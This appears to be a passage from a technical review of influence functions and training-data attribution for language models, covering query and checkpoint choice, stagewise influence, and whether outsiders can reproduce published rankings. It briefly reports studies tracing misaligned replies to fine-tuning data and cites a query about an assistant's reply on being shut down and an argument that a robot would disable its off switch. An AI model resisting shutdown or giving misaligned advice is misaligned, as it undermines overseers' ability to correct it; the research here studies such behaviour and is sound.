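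The Hessian approximation was the same, so the gain can't come from better curvature. It came from using a query closer to what the test measured. The loss on particular replies does not estimate an evilness rating, so the result supports choosing a query that matches the intended claim. It is weaker evidence that loss queries give wrong estimates of influence on the loss itself.

Estimates from a concept query also depend on the query, because the test text still enters through the gradient and the user has to choose the direction $v$ and the layer. Kowal and colleagues also derive faster versions by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and dropping the terms that involve the test text. The fastest takes the dot product of $v$ with the model's activity on each training example, and it scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. That score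 uses no prompts, so its dependence on the query comes entirely from how the user obtained $v$.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) dealt with the same problem by contrasting replies to the same question. They asked a misaligned model 44 questions, sampled ten replies to each, and had a judge score every reply. They weighted each reply's gradient by the difference between its score and the average for that question. Features common to good and bad replies, such as being in English or offering advice, should largely cancel.

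They checked whether the choice of questions mattered by building the query from 22, 36 or all 44 of them. For each query, they split the training data into ten equal groups by score and trained a separate model on each group. The relationship between a group's rank and the misalignment of the model trained on it was very similar for all three query sizes. Queries built from one type of question, such as safety emergencies, also worked for the other types, though they worked slightly better for the matching type.

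This result is much more encouraging than the refusal results, but the two tests measure different things. Paulo and colleagues compared the effects of training on groups of about 590 examples. Two query sets could disagree about many individual examples and still produce groups with the same average effect, as we would expect if broad patterns survive.

### Which checkpoint supplies the gradients

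Wang and colleagues found that the choice of checkpoint often matters a great deal, and that a later one can be worse, although in theory the last should be the safest place to compute the gradients. On MNIST, the fully connected network had its best LDS with gradients from the fifth epoch, but gradients from that epoch did poorly for the ResNet-9 on two-class CIFAR. They leave the reason as an open question. One possibility is that a network that has fitted its training data has tiny gradients on most examples, so a few unusual examples dominate the scores.

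The LDS compares the scores from every checkpoint with the same fully trained models, so the differences between checkpoints are errors in estimating one target, not answers to different questions. There is a rule for choosing the damping without retraining, but none for choosing the checkpoint.

A user can also ask which examples were helping the model at an earlier checkpoint, and that question changes the target of the estimate.

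### Influence that changes sign

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that one example's influence on another changes during training. They start from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models whose weights the data doesn't fully determine. It predicts that such models can learn in stages, with abrupt transitions between them. They measure influence with the Bayesian influence function, the covariance between the two examples' losses.

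Suppose that near a transition the weights have probability $\pi$ of being in the old phase and $1-\pi$ of being in the new one. The covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j\mid\text{phase})\big]}_{\text{within phases}}+\underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta_i\,\delta_j}_{\text{between phases}},$$

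where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two phases in the average loss on example $i$. The second part almost vanishes when one phase dominates and is largest at $\pi=0.5$. If the covariance within each phase is −0.1 and both examples lose 1 unit of loss in the transition, the total goes from −0.1 to 0.15 at the midpoint and back to −0.1. A positive covariance means that training on one example helps the other. The example would thus be harmful, then briefly helpful, then harmful again.

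Lee and colleagues tested the idea on a small linear network that learns the features of various objects. The network learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. During the first stage, training on "dog" helped the network with "sparrow", since both are animals. During the second stage it hurt, because the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. The estimated influence peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction.

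Lee and colleagues checked these estimates by removing an example, retraining, and tracking the loss on the other objects throughout. The losses followed a pattern similar to the estimates. They also removed examples for only short periods, and the effect was largest when the period coincided with the predicted peak. So the changes of sign in this network are not artifacts of the estimator. They also report that, in language models, influence between words and symbols with a structural role, such as delimiters, shifts abruptly at known stages of development. This agreement in timing is weaker evidence than the retraining.

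The labels "harmful" and "helpful" in a ranking may apply only to one stage of training. A user who scored only a checkpoint from the network's second stage would list "dog" as harmful to "sparrow" and miss its earlier help. Matlin and colleagues conclude that, for developers, the value of a change to the data depends on the current checkpoint, the data mixture and the remaining training budget. Documents that helped a skill to form may add little once the model has it, so a ranking of past influence doesn't show which documents would be most useful to train on next.

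### Progress towards the final weights

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, followed influence through the whole of pretraining. They used 18 runs from the Pythia and PolyPythia families, open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Each run has 154 public checkpoints. Their measure has no query. An example's contribution at step $t$ is the amount by which its update reduces the squared distance between the current weights $\theta_t$ and the final weights $\theta^\star$:

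$$c(z)=2\,u_z^\top(\theta^\star-\theta_t)-u_z^\top u,$$

where $u_z$ is the example's share of the update and $u$ is the update from its whole batch. Most steps have no saved weights, so they substituted the latest checkpoint. On the smallest model, the Spearman correlation between this approximation and the exact contribution was 0.592 early in training, 0.811 in the middle and 0.947 late.

In the model with 1.4 billion weights, science and computing texts made up a large part of the lowest-scoring 5% during the first half of training. Their share later fell, while literature's share grew. Among the highest-scoring 5%, the share of science and computing texts tended to grow. Models of the same size trained with different random seeds showed similar shifts, except for one whose training failed. Changing the order of the data altered the pattern somewhat more than changing the starting weights.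 Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite for leave-one-out effects on small image datasets.

The shift is less consistent across model sizes. In the lowest 5%, the models with at least 410 million weights behaved much alike, but in the two smallest models the share of science and computing rose towards the end of training. In the highest 5%, the direction of change was not the same for all six sizes. The evidence that the useful mix changes during training is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes in any particular order.

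Nishida and colleagues measure everything against the final model, which lets them compare early and late stages of one run. This is hard to do with losses because an early model may be unable to do the task at all. But the scores change with the choice of endpoint. To measure the difference, they recomputed the contributions for the 1.4-billion-weight model with an earlier checkpoint in place of the final one at step 143,000. They averaged the agreement between the two sets of scores over five short training intervals, starting at steps 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 115,000 and 130,000.

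| Reference step | Intervals that come after it | Mean Spearman correlation with the original scores | Mean if those intervals were exactly reversed and the rest unchanged | Mean overlap of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4 of 5 | −0.554 | −0.6 | 0.064 |
| 70,000 | 3 of 5 | −0.174 | −0.2 | 0.316 |
| 120,000 | 1 of 5 | 0.566 | 0.6 | 0.680 |
| 140,000 | None | 0.997 | 1.0 | 0.972 |

The second and fourth columns suggest a simple explanation for the negative correlations. Once training has passed the reference, an update that brings the weights closer to the final model usually takes them further from the reference, so the ranking reverses. If the order were exactly reversed in those intervals and identical in the others, the averages would be very close to the reported ones. Nishida and colleagues give only the averages, so this is an inference. If it is right, the overall ranking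 at a given step depends rather little on which later checkpoint serves as the endpoint.

The top of the ranking is less stable. The overlap averaged 0.064 over five intervals, so it was at most 0.32 in any one of them. Even between steps 10,000 and 11,000, when the model was still moving toward its weights at step 30,000, at least two thirds of the top 5% therefore changed with the endpoint.

Using a run's final weights as the reference also limits comparisons between runs. Two runs end at different weights, so a contribution of the same size doesn't mean the same thing in both. Domain shares can be compared between runs, as Nishida and colleagues do, but raw scores can't. Distance between weights also doesn't measure behaviour. When Nishida and colleagues scored the same examples by the loss on held-out text from one domain, the result depended heavily on the domain. With science as the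 query, science texts were strongly over-represented among the top-scoring examples early in training, and the shift from literature to science did not consistently reappear. The 18 runs support conclusions about which data moved the weights towards their endpoint, but a user who wants to know which data taught the model to reason or write still has to pick a query.

### The same data in a different model

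Paulo and colleagues also tested whether a ranking computed on one model holds for another, using datasets of bad career, car and education advice, each with 5,900 training examples. They fine-tuned models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families on the same data, and all became misaligned.

Influence scores differed between models. For the car advice, most pairs of models had Spearman correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, and for the other two datasets some correlations were negative. Scores from different seeds of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so training noise explains only part of the difference between models. Dividing the car-advice correlations by 0.8, a standard correction for noise in both lists, raises them to roughly 0.4 to 0.75.

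Retraining gives some evidence that the remaining differences between the models' rankings are real. On the career data, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned replies about 45% of the time after fine-tuning. Randomly removing a fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the fifth that OLMo's own scores ranked highest lowered it to about 40%, and removing the lowest-ranked fifth raised it to almost 55%. Scores from other models moved the rate in the same direction, but generally by less. The same held when Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned. A model's own scores would have no particular advantage if the models differed only because each gave a noisy estimate of one shared ranking.

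Some of the disagreement between models may still be error in the estimates. Paulo and colleagues compared models using the cosine similarity of gradients compressed to 256 dimensions per module, which leaves out curvature, and they note that they had no true influence values to check against. They had found that this method and EK-FAC gave similar filtering results on OLMo, but nobody has shown that its errors are equally small in every model. Scores sometimes transferred as well between model families as within one, and transfer between two Qwen models sometimes worked better in one direction than the other.

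## Could an outsider with the full corpus reproduce a published ranking?

Suppose a developer publishes a list of the documents that most influenced one of its model's answers, then gives an outside researcher the entire pretraining corpus. Whether the researcher can reproduce the list depends on what "reproduce" means. It can refer to three tests:

- **Recomputation** means running the same calculation on the same inputs and getting the same list.
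- **Reanalysis** means changing choices that careful people make differently, such as the damping or the layers, and reaching the same conclusion.
- **Retraining** means training a model without the top documents and finding that the answer changes about as much as the scores predicted.

Recomputing a ranking can give the same list even when the list is wrong, because a bug or a crude approximation puts the same wrong documents at the top every time. A reanalysis can also support the original broad conclusion even if few of the same documents appear on its list.

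Three studies of pretraining data from AI companies show how far an outsider would get. Two are the familiar studies by Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic and by Chang and colleagues at Google. In the third, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models solve simple maths problems by retrieving answers they have seen before. For each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, they ranked five million documents by their influence on 40 factual answers and 40 worked solutions.

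The top 500 documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the maths questions, they contained 7.4% of the answers for the smaller model and none for the larger one. These documents often showed a method instead, such as code that calculates the slope of a line. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others.

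### What the three studies disclose

| Item | Grosse and colleagues | Ruis and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 52 billion weights | 35 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
| Checkpoint | Final pretrained weights | Base model for documents and curvature, instruction-tuned model for queries | Final pretrained weights |
| Damping | 0.1 times the mean curvature of each layer | No value in the main text | Mixing weight of 0.90 or 0.99 in place of damping |
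| Data for the curvature estimate | Labels sampled from the model's own predictions | 100,000 documents spread across pretraining | Gradients of the training passages and of the queries |
| Layers | MLP only | MLP only | All except the token embedding |
| Candidate set | 10,000 sequences with the most word overlap, or at least 10 million sampled sequences | 5 million sampled documents | All 365 million passages |
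| Compression | Query gradients reduced to rank 32 | Query gradients reduced to low rank | Every gradient projected to 65,536 numbers |
| Adjustment of scores | Usually hides sequences whose influence sits in a few words | Divides by the information in the answer, and by gradient length before reading the top documents | Scales every gradient to length 1 |
| Queries | Full list in an appendix | All queries and answers in the supplement | 5,415 factual prompts in the main test |

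Chang and colleagues come closest to giving an outsider everything needed to reproduce their ranking. They trained their models on C4, a public web corpus, and list the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. They also released their prompts, the model's outputs and a browser for viewing the top passages. They do not announce a release of the trained weights in the paper.

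Ruis and colleagues state that their models and pretraining data are proprietary. They computed document gradients with the base model and query gradients with the instruction-tuned model. Cohere has published a version of the 35-billion-weight model, but that version was trained further after instruction tuning, so an outsider who used it would be analysing a third model even if they followed the paper's method exactly.

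Anthropic developed the four models in Grosse and colleagues' study for research, separately from its commercial assistant Claude. Many of the queries came from conversations with an AI assistant built on a larger model than any of the four, so the shutdown reply came from a different model than the one whose gradients produced the ranking. Grosse and colleagues say their results concern how a pretrained model came to be able to produce such a reply, not why the finished assistant gave it.

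### What the corpus leaves out

The most obvious thing an outsider would lack is the model's weights. They could train a new 8-billion-parameter model from Chang and colleagues' recipe, but its influence scores would differ from the original's, just as scores differed between seeds in Paulo and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

An outsider would need more than the weights to recompute Chang and colleagues' ranking. Before projecting a gradient, they divide each component by the square root of the optimiser's running average of its squared values from training. A developer has to save these averages and release them separately from the weights. The projection also uses matrices of random numbers, and an outsider who draws new ones will get slightly different scores. Drawing new random labels for Grosse and colleagues' curvature estimate also changes the scores slightly.

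The outsider would also need every other query. Chang and colleagues noticed that many top passages merely resembled the template of the prompt, such as "is located in the following country:". To reduce this, they combined two curvature matrices,

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}},$$

where $R_{\text{train}}$ comes from the training passages and $R_{\text{eval}}$ from the queries. Inverting $R$ shrinks the directions in which the queries have large gradients in common. They set $\lambda$ so that this affected about 1,000 of the 65,536 directions. The ranking for one prompt therefore depends on the other prompts in the set, and someone who computed it for that prompt alone would get a different list.

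If a study scored a sample, an outsider needs that sample to reproduce the ranking. Ruis and colleagues drew theirs to include several documents from each training batch. The corpus doesn't record which documents shared a batch or where the developer cut long texts into pieces, and cutting them differently changes the gradients. Ruis and colleagues used 512-token pieces because longer ones usually cover several topics and are hard to interpret.

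The corpus is more useful for checking a study's claims about the text. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their results could also arise if the models retrieve solutions to maths problems from documents too rare to appear in a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, but they consider this unlikely. In a partial search of the sample, they found answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning also mostly lacked the shared pattern of influence. With the full corpus, an outsider could search for the missing solutions directly. Finding them would show that the models had seen them, but measuring their influence would still require the weights.

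### How much of a top 500 survives a small change

Suppose two codebases, two damping values or two training runs produce two lists of scores for the same five million documents, and the scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. The lists would share about 54% of their top 1%, but only about 36% of their top 500. The table gives the overlap for other correlations and for the top ten.

| Correlation between the two lists | Shared top 1% (50,000 documents) | Shared top 500 | Shared top 10 |
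|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 38% | 19% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 36% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 85% | 78% | 73% |

A document needs a score about 3.72 standard deviations above the mean to reach the top 500 of one list. If the two lists' scores have a correlation of 0.9, a document exactly at that cut-off has an expected score of 3.35 in the other list, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so it has about a 20% chance of passing the same cut-off there. For a document at the top 1% cut-off, the chance is about 30%. Higher up a list, documents' places depend more on errors that happened to raise their scores.

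Ruis and colleagues' strongest evidence on recomputation is a reported correlation of more than 0.99 between scores from their internal code and those from a public implementation of EK-FAC. This makes a serious coding error unlikely. But they searched the top 500 documents for answers, and at a correlation of exactly 0.99, assuming normally distributed scores, about 110 of those documents would still differ.

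Assuming a normal distribution probably underestimates the overlap. Grosse and colleagues found that the highest influence scores follow a power law, so extreme scores are much more common than in a normal distribution, and the most extreme documents score further above the rest. If the two lists followed a joint Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, they would share about two thirds of their top 500 at a correlation of 0.9. The overlap therefore depends on the shape of the tail as well as the correlation, so readers can't calculate it from a study that reports only the correlation.

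A partly different list isn't always a serious problem. Grosse and colleagues found that scores above 0.1 were rare. A score of 0.1 means that adding the sequence to the training data once more would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 0.1. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the replies they studied came from the combined contributions of many sequences. If hundreds of documents each contribute a little, replacing some with near-equals changes the explanation very little. The difference matters more to someone who wants to blame, pay for or delete a particular document.

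### Changing the choices

Each team varied some of its own choices, and the results show which ones an outsider would most need to match.

Chang and colleagues varied the most approximation choices. They used mean reciprocal rank to measure whether a ranking found a sentence that states the fact being tested. They also computed a "tail-patch" score to measure whether the top passages affected the model. For each of the top ten passages, they trained the final model for one step on that passage alone and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, then averaged the changes. The table gives results for the 8-billion-weight model on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

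| Ranking method | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of projected gradients | 0.064 | 0.35 |
| Same, with gradients scaled to length 1 | 0.266 | 0.65 |
| Same, with optimiser averages and curvature | 0.295 | 0.87 |
| Same, with query curvature mixed in (TrackStar) | 0.365 | 0.90 |
| BM25 keyword search | 0.592 | 0.41 |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | 0.52 |

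Scaling the gradients made the largest difference, raising the mean reciprocal rank from 0.003 to 0.252 in the search over all 365 million passages. An outsider who missed this step would get an almost useless list, even with the right weights and corpus. Replacing the loss with the log-odds or the logit lowered the mean reciprocal rank only from 0.295 to 0.293 or 0.288.

Chang and colleagues' main conclusion, that the text that states a fact is often not the text that most affects the model's answer, held up better than the scores did. When they reworded the prompts twice, TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.365 to 0.331 and 0.299. But with all three wordings, BM25 was better at finding sentences that state the fact, and TrackStar's passages had at least twice the effect on the model.

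Grosse and colleagues found that the choice of layers changed what the top passages were about. For a query about a superintelligent AI, they re-ranked the 10,000 most influential sequences three times, each time using a different third of the 52-billion-weight model's layers but the same curvature estimate. With the upper third, the top passage was about how "learning organizations" survive in business, and it shared the phrase "survive and thrive" with the model's reply. With the middle third, it was an argument that a robot told to fetch coffee would want to disable its own off switch. With the lower third, it was a passage about fake video that contained the word "superintelligent".

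They also compared the full and compressed versions of the query gradients. For the shutdown query, the two sets of scores were highly correlated.

Sindlinger and colleagues simplify what Grosse and colleagues found when they summarise it as a signal driven by surface-level features rather than semantic content. Grosse and colleagues reported that pattern for their smallest model, which has 810 million weights. In one query, an assistant turns down a deal that would trade harmlessness for helpfulness. The smallest model's top passage merely shared the phrase "a race to the bottom" with the query, whereas the largest model's top passage discussed how to design the objectives of AI agents.

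Grosse and colleagues made a less subjective comparison using translation. They took the top English sequences for two queries and measured how much those sequences influenced Korean and Turkish versions of the same queries. The sequences had almost no influence in the smallest model, and their influence grew with model size. Shared words can't explain influence across languages, so this supports the view that larger models draw on more abstract similarities.

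The larger models also showed surface effects. Training sequences had a significant influence only if a phrase related to the prompt came before a phrase related to the completion, and reversing the order reduced the influence to nearly zero. An outsider who tested only small open models could find surface similarity everywhere and wrongly conclude that the published result had failed to replicate.

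Ruis and colleagues' main reanalysis used control questions. They also divided each score by the length of the document's gradient before reading the top documents, so their lists and their statistics on the size of influence come from different versions of the scores. Some noise remained, since the top document for the maths question whose influence was most concentrated at the top of the ranking was unrelated to that question.

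### Checks that stop short of retraining

None of the three teams retrained a model on a reduced pretraining corpus, and each used a substitute instead. Chang and colleagues call retraining intractable at full scale. Grosse and colleagues say it would be prohibitively expensive and a poor match for what influence functions estimate.

Chang and colleagues used the tail-patch test, which measures the effect of seeing a passage once more at the end of training. A passage that taught the model a fact early on may have little effect then, because the model already gives the right answer a high probability. The test also favours gradient methods. One training step on a passage changes the answer's probability roughly in proportion to the dot product of the passage's gradient and the answer's gradient, which is close to what TrackStar computes and unrelated to how BM25 works. TrackStar's lead over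 BM25 is therefore good evidence that its approximations work, but weaker evidence that its top passages caused the original behaviour.

Ruis and colleagues removed the fine-tuning documents that most influenced a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to reasoning and reading questions, then fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed documents at random or by gradient similarity. This supports the method where retraining is feasible. It doesn't test the five-million-document rankings, which are for a base model trained on a far larger corpus.

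Grosse and colleagues instead compared their influence estimates with the proximal Bregman response function. They acknowledge that they did not test how well that function reflects the training phenomena they want to understand.

### What other groups have repeated

Ruis and colleagues' study is the closest thing to a replication of Grosse and colleagues' study. Ruis and colleagues used the same EK-FAC method on the same type of layer in another company's models and also found that the top scores follow a power law. This is some evidence that the shape of the distribution doesn't depend on one developer's models. But the two studies aren't fully independent, because Juhan Bae was a lead contributor to Anthropic's study and a co-author of Cohere's.

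Sindlinger and colleagues trained their own models and used the open-source Bergson library to test Chang and colleagues' method on them. Following Ruis and colleagues, they scored a sample of five million texts. Their paired models come closest to a retraining test, but the two models in each pair saw their training data in independent orders. Part of the difference between them could be training noise rather than an effect of the missing sentences.

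In Li and colleagues' 2024 tests on Llama-2 and Mistral, influence functions did poorly on most tasks. These results are sometimes taken as evidence against the published rankings, but the tests used LoRA fine-tuning and small datasets, so they cast doubt on the method without directly contradicting any of the companies' rankings. None of these groups recomputed another team's ranking with the original weights, so they tested methods and conclusions rather than the rankings themselves.

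Three teams using different models all found that much of the text ranked most influential for a factual answer doesn't state the answer. In Chang and colleagues' results for moderately common facts, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of a name in it. For Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model, most of K-FAC's top sentences for facts mentioned only one part of the fact. In Ruis and colleagues' study, the answer was missing from the top 500 documents for 45% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 70% with the larger one.

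The three studies could also share an error, because they all adjusted these rankings for gradient length, the step that Sindlinger and colleagues blame for pushing short fragments to the top. A fourth study that skipped this adjustment, or corrected for long documents differently, would be a stronger check than one that repeated it.

### What would make a ranking checkable

Outsiders who try to recompute a ranking are held back mostly by what the developer hasn't disclosed. If a developer releases the weights, code, settings and random seeds, an outsider with the corpus should get nearly the same scores. Ruis and colleagues' results agreed with those from public code, which suggests that this is realistic. Sindlinger and colleagues have released their code, trained models and a grammatically annotated corpus of ten billion tokens, so anyone can recompute their rankings. Their models are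 also small enough for a university group to retrain.

For the companies' studies, the main expense is computing the gradients. Grosse and colleagues estimate that doing this for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, which for models of that time meant millions of dollars. Chang and colleagues' model trained on C4 for two epochs, so computing one gradient per passage takes about half the compute of the training run, not counting projection. The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes. Once they are stored, an outsider could change the mixing weight or the queries without another pass over the corpus, but would have to recompute the gradients for a different checkpoint.

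Sampling makes the calculation much smaller. Ruis and colleagues' five million documents contain about 2.5 billion tokens, less than a sixtieth of C4. Their lists therefore show the most influential documents in the sample, not in the whole corpus. Grosse and colleagues estimated that, for most queries, five million random sequences would contain about as many highly influential ones as the top ten results of a word-overlap search of the whole corpus.

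Some useful disclosures would take almost no compute. A full set of scores for 80 queries and five million documents is 400 million numbers, which fit in less than two gigabytes. With the scores and the document identifiers, an outsider could measure overlap at any depth instead of inferring it from a correlation. The developer could publish these even if it couldn't release the documents.

A team could also test several damping values in a single pass over the documents. The gradient of a training document doesn't depend on the damping, which matters only when the query gradient is multiplied by the inverse Hessian, so the same query at five damping values can be scored as five queries. Memory limits how many queries fit in one pass. Ruis and colleagues could hold about 80, which would allow 16 questions at five damping values each. A document that stays in the top 500 at all five values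 is a more robust result than one that appears there at only one.

Measuring how a ranking varies across training seeds requires pretraining more models, which no developer is likely to do just to check one. Outsiders can study this variation with the open Pythia and PolyPythia runs, though those models are much smaller than the 52-billion-parameter model.

Researchers can do less retraining when others share their retrained models. The dattri library from Deng and colleagues includes trained models for six benchmark settings covering images, text and music, so users can test a method without the hundreds or thousands of training runs that some measures require. In their comparison, influence functions with an explicit inverse did much better than random for logistic regression but about the same as random for neural networks. TRAK did best in most settings. A collection like this can show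 that a method works on the models it contains, but it can't confirm a ranking for someone else's model, because that requires models retrained with the same recipe and corpus as that model.

Before publishing a list, a developer could train a much smaller model on its own corpus, compute a new ranking for that model, and repeat Dai and colleagues' removal test on it. If removing the top documents changed the model much more than removing random ones, the method would have found documents that matter in that corpus. But the test would miss any influence that appears only in larger models, which is the kind Grosse and colleagues found most interesting.
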